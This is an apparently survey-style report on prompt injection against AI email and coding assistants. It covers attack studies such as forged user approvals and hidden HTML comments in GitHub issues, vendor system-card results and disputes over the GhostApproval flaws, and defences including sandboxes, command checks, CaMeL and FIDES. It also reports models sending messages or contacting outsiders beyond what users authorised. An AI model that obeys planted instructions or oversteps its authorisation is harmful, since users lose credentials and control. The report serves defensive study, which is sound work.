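Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show how large the difference can be for a single model. They tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. As in their SecAlign test, the user hadn't authorised any replies, so any email the assistant sent was a failure. The assistant sent an email in 0.67% of cases when they used the emails from their paired collection, which were written without feedback from the assistant.

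Another copy of the same model then wrote the emails. It had access to the assistant's system prompt, and after each failure a judging model gave it feedback on which part of the deception had worked. It had three separate runs of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

The first email was enough in roughly 60% of cases, so persistence doesn't explain the whole increase. Much of it must come from how the attacking model wrote its emails and from its access to the system prompt. The most common strategy was to invent an earlier message in which the user had given permission. Before the revisions, the assistant identified this permission as the sender's claim, but afterwards it described it as the user's own statement.

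The successful emails also worked on models they weren't written for. Unchanged, they succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore test emails on one product and use them against another, although with a lower success rate.

Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 were the two detectors that could hardly tell the paired emails apart. A detector gives each email a score for how much it resembles an attack. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen email of the suspicious kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen email of the other kind. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. These figures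 are for the unrevised pairs and don't measure how many of the revised attacks a detector would have stopped.

Some of this also applies to coding assistants. A README or an issue can contain an invented approval just as an email can, and the model has the same difficulty checking it. The stranger can also rehearse the attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran a side test without an attacker that covered code, email, project management and finance. In 300 conversations, a user delegated a limited job and someone later asked for something outside it. Three models carried out 30–36% of these requests when they had seen no earlier exchanges, and 7–25% when they had seen examples of legitimate requests.

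The 96.7% success rate against the email assistant doesn't carry over to coding assistants. Sending email is an email assistant's most ordinary action, and a single call to do so counted as success. In the running example, the assistant would have to read a credential and send it to an unknown address while fixing a test, which looks much stranger. Email threads also often quote the user's real messages, so a forged one fits in, whereas a README rarely quotes the developer who downloads it. A coding assistant may also have a sandbox or a reviewing model between the tool call and its effect. But these differences don't protect against a request that fits the task, such as running a set-up command with a changed address.

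In another of their experiments, a colleague's message combined a request the assistant was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't, again without any deception. GPT-5.2 contacted an outsider without permission in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Stating limits clearly therefore seems worthwhile for preventing honest mistakes, though it won't stop someone who forges the approval.

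### What model developers report

Developers publish results from their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat compared the cards from spring 2026 and found they had little in common. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 included prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. VentureBeat found no published injection test in Google's documents for Gemini 3. In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat found only one developer that published results both with and without safeguards.

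Nobody can rank the three companies from these cards. A single score against known attacks may look better than a rate after 200 attempts only because the test was easier, and a company that publishes no figure can't be compared at all.

The figures vary widely even within one card. SuperAlign reproduces results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded in 17.8% of cases. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment with terminal tools, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. The coding result is encouraging, but it may not hold in a less restricted environment. It doesn't contradict the 16.7% that *AutoRedClaw* reports for Claude Code, because the model, attacks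 and environment were different.

A fairer comparison between companies comes from tests that put several models through the same attacks. The security firm Gray Swan runs one of these, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes its results from Anthropic's Opus 5 card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Opus 4.8. All of them give the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts:

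| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The differences are too large to dismiss, even though the company whose model did best published them. They give a developer choosing between these models for work with strangers' files a reason to prefer Opus 5. The table doesn't predict how often an attack on Claude Code or Codex would succeed, because those products add their own rules, reviewers and sandboxes. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but it would be misleading to compare that figure with another model's rate for 15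 attempts.

The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. Less than a year earlier, on another Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests differ, so these figures can't be compared directly, but the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the same test suggests real progress. The post on Schneier's blog seems right that the general problem has no solution and that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

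The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in the card. It also reports that the new model follows malicious instructions more readily than earlier models in some circumstances. Anthropic ran its agent tests in Claude Code and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the results reflect the model's behavior more closely than the product's.

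The UK government's AI Security Institute worked with Gray Swan on ART, a benchmark on which Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with 1, 10 and 100 attempts per case. The institute was also one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

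Laboratory tests can mislead when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that those two models expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It isn't clear whether this would make prompt injection tests overstate or understate the risk. A model that thinks it is being tested might be unusually careful with the README, or it might send the credential because it assumes the credential is fake.

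## What reports and counts from deployed tools show

Researchers choose the attacks in laboratory tests, so the results can't show how often real attackers try. Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from vulnerability reports and from counts of prompt injections planted in public places. A vulnerability report describes a failure that someone produced in a released product, which proves that the failure is possible in the versions tested. The counts give an idea of how often attackers try, but neither source shows how often attacks succeed against real users.

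### GhostApproval

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security firm Wiz on 8 July 2026, reports that a hostile project could get six coding assistants to change files outside the project's folder, which could give an attacker control of the machine. User approval failed as a protection because the approval prompts named the wrong file, appeared too late or didn't appear at all.

| Product | Vendor's response | Situation on 8 July 2026 |
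|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fix in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fix in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fix since 22 May |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report | No fix yet |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report | No fix yet |
| Claude Code | Rejected the report | Current versions warn the user |

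AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists affected plugins for four code editors and gives updating as the only remedy. NIST's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, the entry for Cursor's flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, shows a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. GitHub assigned that score, and NIST had not yet added its own.

Other teams found much the same weakness. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two related flaws that the security company Cato Networks reported to Cursor on 19 February, eight days before Wiz's report. Cursor first rejected the reports because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers. After Cato went directly to the security team, Cursor reopened them and shipped both fixes in version 3.0 on 2 April. In May, Adversa AI described the same pattern in six assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build, according to The Hacker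 News. These separate discoveries suggest a weakness in how such products are commonly designed rather than one programmer's mistake.

Anthropic answered Wiz's report within a day, calling the scenario "outside our current threat model". The user had confirmed trust in the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit, so Anthropic considered the decision the user's. It gave a similar answer to TrustFall. Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information. In its test of Claude Code, the file that would change was identified in the model's reasoning, but the approval prompt showed a different one. Wiz calls this a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim to have the definitive answer.

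Anthropic's position has some merit because, as with TrustFall, a developer who runs a hostile project's tests without a sandbox accepts the same risk. But the assistant still asks about individual edits after the user trusts the folder, so that trust can't settle everything. Wiz seems to be right that the user's answer is useful only if the question names the right file. AWS evidently takes a similar view, since it also fixed a second flaw, covered in the same bulletin, that an attacker could exploit only after the user had trusted the project.

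Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about when the warning was introduced. Wiz reports that Claude Code warns users from version 2.1.173 onwards. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. Yet Wiz lists 2.1.42, a later version, as affected. Neither company explains the discrepancy, but the early warning may not have covered every case.

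The disagreement over the label matters less to users than running a current version, but it distorts the public record. A security flaw that the vendor accepts usually gets a CVE number, which identifies its entry in a shared catalogue. Wiz's table lists CVE numbers for Cursor and Amazon Q but none for Claude Code. Anyone comparing products by counting these entries would conclude that Claude Code had been unaffected.

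ITPro and The Hacker News both report no sign that anyone has used GhostApproval in a real attack. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because the attack changes files outside the project. The project's version history doesn't record those changes, so a victim might not notice them for a long time.

### The AI Now Institute's report

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published on the same day, describes developers asking an assistant to check someone else's library for security problems. The protection relied on the models to judge which commands were safe, but they misjudged a hostile program in the library, so it ran without the assistant asking the user.

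Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, who wrote the brief, tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code ran in auto mode, which wasn't yet its default, and Codex used its optional reviewer agent. They used Codex 0.142.4 and four releases of Claude Code, the oldest 2.1.116 and the newest 2.1.199.

Khlaaf and Milanov designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed that something about the added files didn't fit but still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, both models found none, so asking the assistant is a poor way to check a project.

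The AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so readers can't use its brief to calculate a success rate or tell which of the four models is safest. The brief also describes a case in which the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, added an instruction telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while some other agents did not.

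Based on their result, Khlaaf and Milanov recommend that organisations with safety-critical operations not let any AI agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. They argue that even a sandbox isn't enough, because hostile code inside it might exploit a flaw to get out, and they cite two earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. Their experiment is good evidence against relying on a reviewing model alone, but they didn't attempt a sandbox escape, so it doesn't show how well a sandbox would have limited the damage.

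In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, outside expert Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts the weakness but disputes the conclusion. He thinks the problem is a common but flawed set-up in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can access a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as a guardrail. He recommends separating these functions, which would still let organisations use AI for defence.

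The finding fell outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Khlaaf and Milanov contacted the companies anyway and offered to help them verify it. Neither the brief nor Infosecurity Magazine reports a fix or a reply.

### Counting hidden text on GitHub

For their November 2026 census, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware looked for real prompt injection attempts in about 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). These include every public issue and pull request that people and programs created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million in total. The rest come from a public archive that also contains comments and goes back to August 2025. They separately scanned the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks.

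They first searched one month of text for typical attack phrases. Of 123 candidates, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing and testing prompt injection. They then searched for hidden text instead. In issues, pull requests and comments, their program looked only for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't show on the rendered page.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Scan all issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
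| Keep those with hidden text, minus known software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Keep what a fast model flags as aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| Keep what a stronger model confirms | 13,141 |
| Drop items whose hidden text comes entirely from templates | 5,251 |
| Keep what human reviewers confirm | 2,281 |

GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into every new issue or pull request, so the person who opens one may not have written the notes it contains. Without checking for template text, Nakibly and Babo would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the findings that the stronger model had confirmed.

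Human review changed the attack count even more. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the items left after the template check as attacks. Reviewers agreed with 32 of these labels and found 11 more attacks that the model had put in a milder category. The model's labels alone would have given a count more than 20 times as high. The final count could still be too low, because nobody reviewed the items the models had discarded.

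### Who counts as a victim

Nakibly and Babo call hidden text an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, regardless of who wrote it. Reviewers needed a definition that didn't depend on wording, because the same sentence can be harmless or hostile. For example, a project can configure its own agent by telling it to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

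Under this definition, project owners can be attackers. In one of the README attacks, a project's lead developer told any language model reading the file to buy a cryptocurrency token. The definition excludes owners' tests of their own agents, as well as clearly labelled tests that can't do harm. Nakibly and Babo do count messages that claim to be a test but ask an agent to run commands, since a real attacker could make the same claim.

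| What the hidden text does | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates or instructs the project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steers what an agent writes, such as its review language | 374 | 16% |
| Restricts agents, or asks them to identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks another party's agent | 43 | 2% |

Most of the hidden text is therefore not prompt injection in the usual sense. Projects that run several agents need to record which agent is working on what, and hidden comments are convenient because agents and scripts can read them but they don't clutter the page for people. In one project, an agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. To confirm such uses, the reviewers looked for the agent or script that reads each note, and they dropped 1,028 notes that only conventional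 software read or that had no identifiable reader.

From June to September, the rate of such notes rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests. The total rate of hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled over the same period, mostly because of these notes. Attacks showed no clear trend, so the overall increase is not evidence that they became more common.

Attackers could copy these notes, because anyone who can comment can type the same text. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes recording that a change was approved or ready to merge, or that a check was skipped. They observed no attack that copied a note a project uses, and didn't examine whether the agents or scripts check who wrote a note before acting on it. A project that relies on such notes should make sure its agents and scripts do this.

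### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five models, which played the kind of agent the attack addressed. The models could request commands, which the researchers recorded but did not run. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied fully or partly with 8 attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 complied with none, but Sonnet returned no answer in 16 cases and Opus in 22.

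The 19% is imprecise because there were so few attacks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 33%. The attacks also include 11 copies of one text that a single account posted in its own repositories, and Luna ignored every copy. Counting them as one attack raises Luna's rate to 8 in 33, or 24%. Its failures were concentrated in attacks meant to forge an agent's verdict, and it obeyed four of those eight attacks. Seven of its eight failures came when it played an agent that sorts new issues. Projects are likely to choose a small, fast model for that job because the agent has to run on every issue.

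No attack succeeded against the four other models, but they may be less safe in practice than that suggests. Each model faced each attack only once, with a simplified system prompt, and the attackers hadn't written their texts for these models. In laboratory tests, adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, so these results don't establish immunity.

When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any attack. This shows that the hidden text had caused Luna's failures, but it is little evidence that stripping comments works as a general defence. The census included only attacks hidden in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed every attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could put the instructions in visible text, as both July demonstrations did in their READMEs.

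Stripping hidden text also deletes the notes projects use to coordinate their agents, requests that agents identify themselves, and settings for AI reviewers. GitHub still strips it for its Copilot cloud agent. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that a project removes hidden text written by outsiders and keeps its own. This seems sensible, because it denies outsiders an easy way to hide instructions from maintainers. But it doesn't protect the developer in the running example, because to that developer the README's author is the outsider.

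### From one in 3.3 million to the risk of one project

Dividing 142.7 million items by 43 attacks gives one attack in about 3.3 million items. If attackers chose items at random, a project that received 10,000 items a year could expect

10,000 / 3,300,000 ≈ 0.003 attacks a year,

or one in about 330 years.

Attackers don't choose their targets at random. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 9 named tools or output fields of the agent they addressed, so the attackers had probably studied how the project used that agent. Google's Gemini CLI project received four attacks between March and August. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of these attacks was number 28,901, so the project had at least one attack per 7,200 or so issues and pull requests, about 460 times the average rate.

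That comparison is rough, because the average includes comments and picking out the most attacked project exaggerates the contrast. But it shows how far one project's experience can be from the average. The average may well be too high for a project that runs no agents of its own, since 24 of the 43 attacks addressed an agent that the project ran. A maintainer would learn more from asking whether strangers can trigger the project's agents and whether those agents hold valuable credentials.

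Among the two million popular repositories, Nakibly and Babo found four with an attack in the README, or one in 500,000. Two of the four were renamed copies of the other two, so there were only two different attack texts. They found none in 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026. That result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 83,000, by the rule of thumb for samples with no positive cases. These findings are reassuring for someone who downloads an unfamiliar project, but they cover only hidden text that the classifiers could recognise.

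A rate per item also differs from a rate per reading, because one planted line in a popular README could reach thousands of assistants. Attacks also stay available for a long time. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one attacked project had removed the text.

### Attacks and harm outside the count

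The census deliberately excludes visible instructions. It also doesn't cover private repositories, where an employee or contractor might plant text, or source code, commit messages and the instruction files that assistants load automatically. Attackers use some of these channels. The Hacker News reports that in June a worm planted configuration files for AI assistants in a Microsoft Azure repository, and that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. The four README attacks also don't include the instruction that AI Now describes in jqwik. The census covers only a small share of comments, because its only source for them is a public archive that held about 2% of GitHub's new issues in August 2026.

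The number of attacks also doesn't show how many succeeded. Nakibly and Babo contacted no live agent and don't know whether any of the targeted agents obeyed. Six of the 43 attacks were written to send data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so some of the writers may have wanted a reward for finding a flaw rather than the credentials. Nakibly and Babo describe one case of a live agent following hidden text, and it was harmless. A project's template had asked agents to name their tool and model, and an agent did. Counting actual thefts would require records of what the targeted agents did after reading the planted text, which outsiders can seldom get.

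## Limits on damage that do not depend on the model's judgement

Laboratory tests and incident reports can't guarantee that a model will ignore a planted line, so another approach is to assume that it won't. Suppose the README has misled the model completely, and the model proposes whatever tool call the attacker wants. The damage then depends on what that call can do. Limits on the call's effects work equally well whether the attacker tries one wording or fifty. They also cover the project's tests, which can reach the credential without misleading the model.

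*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict form of the principle, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action that harms the system or its environment. A coding assistant can't fully meet this standard, because it has to edit the project after reading it, and an edit can do harm. Developers can still rule out the outcomes they consider worst.

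### Five limits on the running example

The developer could run the assistant and the tests in a container or virtual machine that never received the cloud credential. Then neither the README nor the tests can leak it, whatever command the model proposes. This assumes that no copy remains in a shared folder, an environment variable or an old log, and that no service reachable from inside issues a new one. Without the credential, though, the assistant can't deploy the project or test it against the real cloud account. If the task requires that, the developer can issue a separate credential that expires within the hour and can read only some test data, so a thief gains little. The stranger's code can still read everything else in the environment. If the harness runs there too, that may include the assistant's login to the model provider.

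Making everything outside the project folder read-only stops a misled assistant or a hostile test from making lasting changes there, such as editing the shell's start-up file, the assistant's settings or another project. The operating system has to enforce this on the file that actually changes, since the GhostApproval flaws showed that an approval prompt may name a different file. Some tools keep caches or install packages in the home directory and will fail unless the developer makes exceptions for them. This limit does not keep the credential secret, because a program that can read the file can also send its contents elsewhere.

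Blocking the network stops programs from sending anything out while the block is in place. The block has to cover every process the assistant starts, including name lookups, and any web tools the harness runs itself. The assistant then can't install packages or look up documentation, and tests that need a live service fail, so many developers will prefer a short list of permitted hosts, such as a package registry and GitHub. Such a list prevents leaks only if strangers can't collect data through those hosts, and the altered Nx packages showed that they can through GitHub. It is safer to install the packages first, with the network on and no credential present, and then run the tests with the network off. A credential copied into a project file could still get out later.

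The developer can also delete the whole environment after the task. This removes any background program, altered setting or poisoned memory inside it, provided that the environment shared no writable folder with the laptop and only the changed lines leave it. It takes some set-up time and loses whatever useful notes the assistant had saved. Deletion doesn't undo a theft, which may take only a second.

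Finally, a server can refuse to merge any change until a person has approved it. If the assistant's access token can neither give that approval nor change the rule, no unreviewed code enters the main branch. The reviewer can still miss bad code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hijacked assistant could avoid an obviously dangerous download by adding a reference to a malicious package to the code and leaving the developer to install the package when the build fails. Review also takes time, and it comes too late if a build server with its own credentials has already run the proposed change.

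All of these limits leave the project itself exposed, because the assistant must be able to change it. A misled assistant could make a failing test pass by removing a security check, and a sandbox would allow that edit just as it allows a real fix. Sandboxes have also had security flaws, so their limits hold only if the attacker can't escape.

### Why checking a command's text is weaker

A command check decides from the text of a shell command whether to run it. It needs no separate environment, which makes it attractive, and Claude Code's permission rules are a simple example. A more elaborate one is CARE, from July 2026. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how it processes each command in three stages:

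1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and simple disguises, without running it.
2. It calculates four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how risky the type of operation is (*o*), how sensitive the affected files are (*f*), how well the command matches known attack patterns (*p*) and how suspicious its structure is (*s*).
3. It combines them into a total, 0.3*o* + 0.3*f* + 0.3*p* + 0.1*s*. The command runs if the total is below 0.15, and CARE blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more. In between, CARE blocks it if one of the signals is strong enough by itself, and otherwise asks a language model to decide.

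In one example, a command would have let an attacker's program start again later. It scored 0.6 for its type of operation and zero on everything else, for a total of 0.18. CARE passed it to the language model, which correctly blocked it.

The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands:

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 keyword rules | 17.3% | 0% |
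| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 1.2% |
| A language model asked to judge every command | 67.3% | 11.2% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% |
| CARE with fixed rules only | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| CARE with its language model | 75.9% | 0.9% |

CARE did well in this comparison, although the Llama and Granite models were built to judge text in general, not shell commands. CARE still missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. Lowering the threshold for the fixed rules from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share it caught to 96.8%, but it then blocked 23.1% of the harmless commands.

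Liu and colleagues also calculate what these rates would mean if 1% of an assistant's commands were dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones and about 90 harmless ones, and miss 24 dangerous ones. More than half of the commands it stopped would therefore be harmless, and a developer who noticed this might start to override it.

In another experiment, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and the researchers ran them in an isolated container. Without a check, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the language model to the check raised it to 52.5%, because the model let through commands that the rules had flagged. This may have happened because the same model had written the commands. A developer who fears attacks more than false alarms would do better to use the rules alone.

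Better rules could improve these numbers, but CARE would still have the same weakness as an allow rule for "npm test", because it doesn't check the test files or the user's request. It also checks each command separately, so it can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps. A network block stops both a hostile test and a multi-step attack from sending the credential out, because either would have to open a connection to do so.

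Liu and colleagues say that CARE doesn't replace a sandbox. A sandbox doesn't make a command check unnecessary either, since the check might catch an order to delete the whole project, which a sandbox would normally permit.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Operating-system limits also fall short when an assistant may send messages, because a sandbox can't detect whether the recipient's address came from the user or from a stranger's file. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where the address came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a task in which the assistant finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting.

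1. A planning model receives the user's request, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the chat, the interpreter passes the messages to another model, which has no tools. This quarantined model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it in a variable. The planning model never sees it.
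4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling AI tools to forward all private files. The message may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot call any tools, and the program contains no step that forwards files. The order of the steps was fixed before the message was read.

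The stranger can still post a false address for Bob. The program then runs as planned and sends the message to the wrong person, unless a policy prevents it. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. This would stop the attack, but it would also block the message if the address were correct, because the label records only where the address came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a different policy for email, which requires a trusted subject and text but accepts an untrusted recipient. Under that policy, a stranger could redirect the email but not change what it said. CaMeL's protection therefore depends a good deal on who writes the policies and how well.

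The labels are also needed to protect secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example without labels where the quarantined model reads the user's private notes and a stranger's email, then drafts a reply. An injection makes the model quote the notes in its reply, and the plan sends that reply to the stranger with its steps unchanged.

### What CaMeL achieved, and at what cost

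CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces them for four types of task:

| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks succeeded | o4-mini: completed | o4-mini: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 62.5% | 1 of 144 |
| Office work | 53.8% | 0 of 574 | 81.4% | 0 of 574 |
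| Slack | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 68.6% | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 74.3% | 0 of 140 |

Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. This is consistent with the design, because an attacker can still succeed by supplying a false value that the policy accepts. The share of completed tasks varied far more, and almost all the travel tasks failed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other teams have since rerun CaMeL with less favourable results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) also found very few successful attacks. However, in 5,581 of its cases the attack failed but CaMeL did not finish the user's task either, and in 84% of those it had made at most two tool calls. Some of the attacks may therefore have failed only because the assistant had stopped working.

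Both reruns come from papers that propose competing systems, and both needed CaMeL to work with software or models it wasn't designed for. CaMeL's planning model must also write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful, and that AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't include one. The original tests added this information. A rerun without it would probably do worse, so 30% may understate CaMeL's best performance.

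CaMeLoT, a later extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a rule requires approval before the assistant disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can find a route through the plan that skips the approval and send the plan back to the planning model for repair. In CaMeL, the problem would surface only at that step, perhaps after an hour of work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt. This is a gap for developers, who often paste error messages into their requests.

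### FIDES and the design patterns

A CaMeL planner writes its whole program in advance, whereas FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planner choose one step at a time and hides only the data that would make its context less trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of tool nor its arguments. The second allows data to be sent through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. A developer can relax the first policy for a particular argument, for example to let the body of a message contain text from the web.

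FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among 1,000 options carries about ten, which is too little to convey a new instruction. A policy may therefore accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text. Even a one-bit answer can still do damage if the question is important enough, such as whether the employer has approved the set-up service.

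With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against all the planners tested, including FIDES, so hiding data wasn't enough by itself. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same policies, and 16% more with o1. Costa and colleagues note that their guarantee covers direct flows of data. An observer who sees which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may still learn something about a secret.

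Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns, ranging from rigid to flexible. In the most rigid, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Others fix a plan in advance, process each untrusted document separately, split the work between a planning model and a quarantined one, or have the model write a program, as in CaMeL. The last removes the user's prompt from the context once it is no longer needed, in case the prompt itself contains an attack.

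In the safest design they consider for a coding assistant, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The assistant sees only this list. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the assistant also loses all explanations and examples. That might be acceptable when a developer wants to use a stranger's library. It doesn't help with repairing the stranger's project, because the assistant would have to read the code itself.

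### Can a coding assistant plan before it reads?

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer solve it regardless of what the data contain. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" qualifies if the planner can forward the emails without reading them. Fixing a failing test is not data independent, because the right edit depends on the error message and the code.

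CaMeL could still attempt the repair with a general plan. The program would run the test, ask the quarantined model for a corrected file, save that file and run the test again, up to five times. This might work for a small mistake in one file. But if the error message is about a missing package, the plan would already need to include an installation step, and the package's name would come from the stranger's project. A policy that requires a trusted name would block the repair, but without that requirement the stranger could choose what the developer installs.

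The planner could try to anticipate more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next click normally depends on what has just appeared. The planner wrote down all the alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice covers the page. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance the best models achieve without this restriction.

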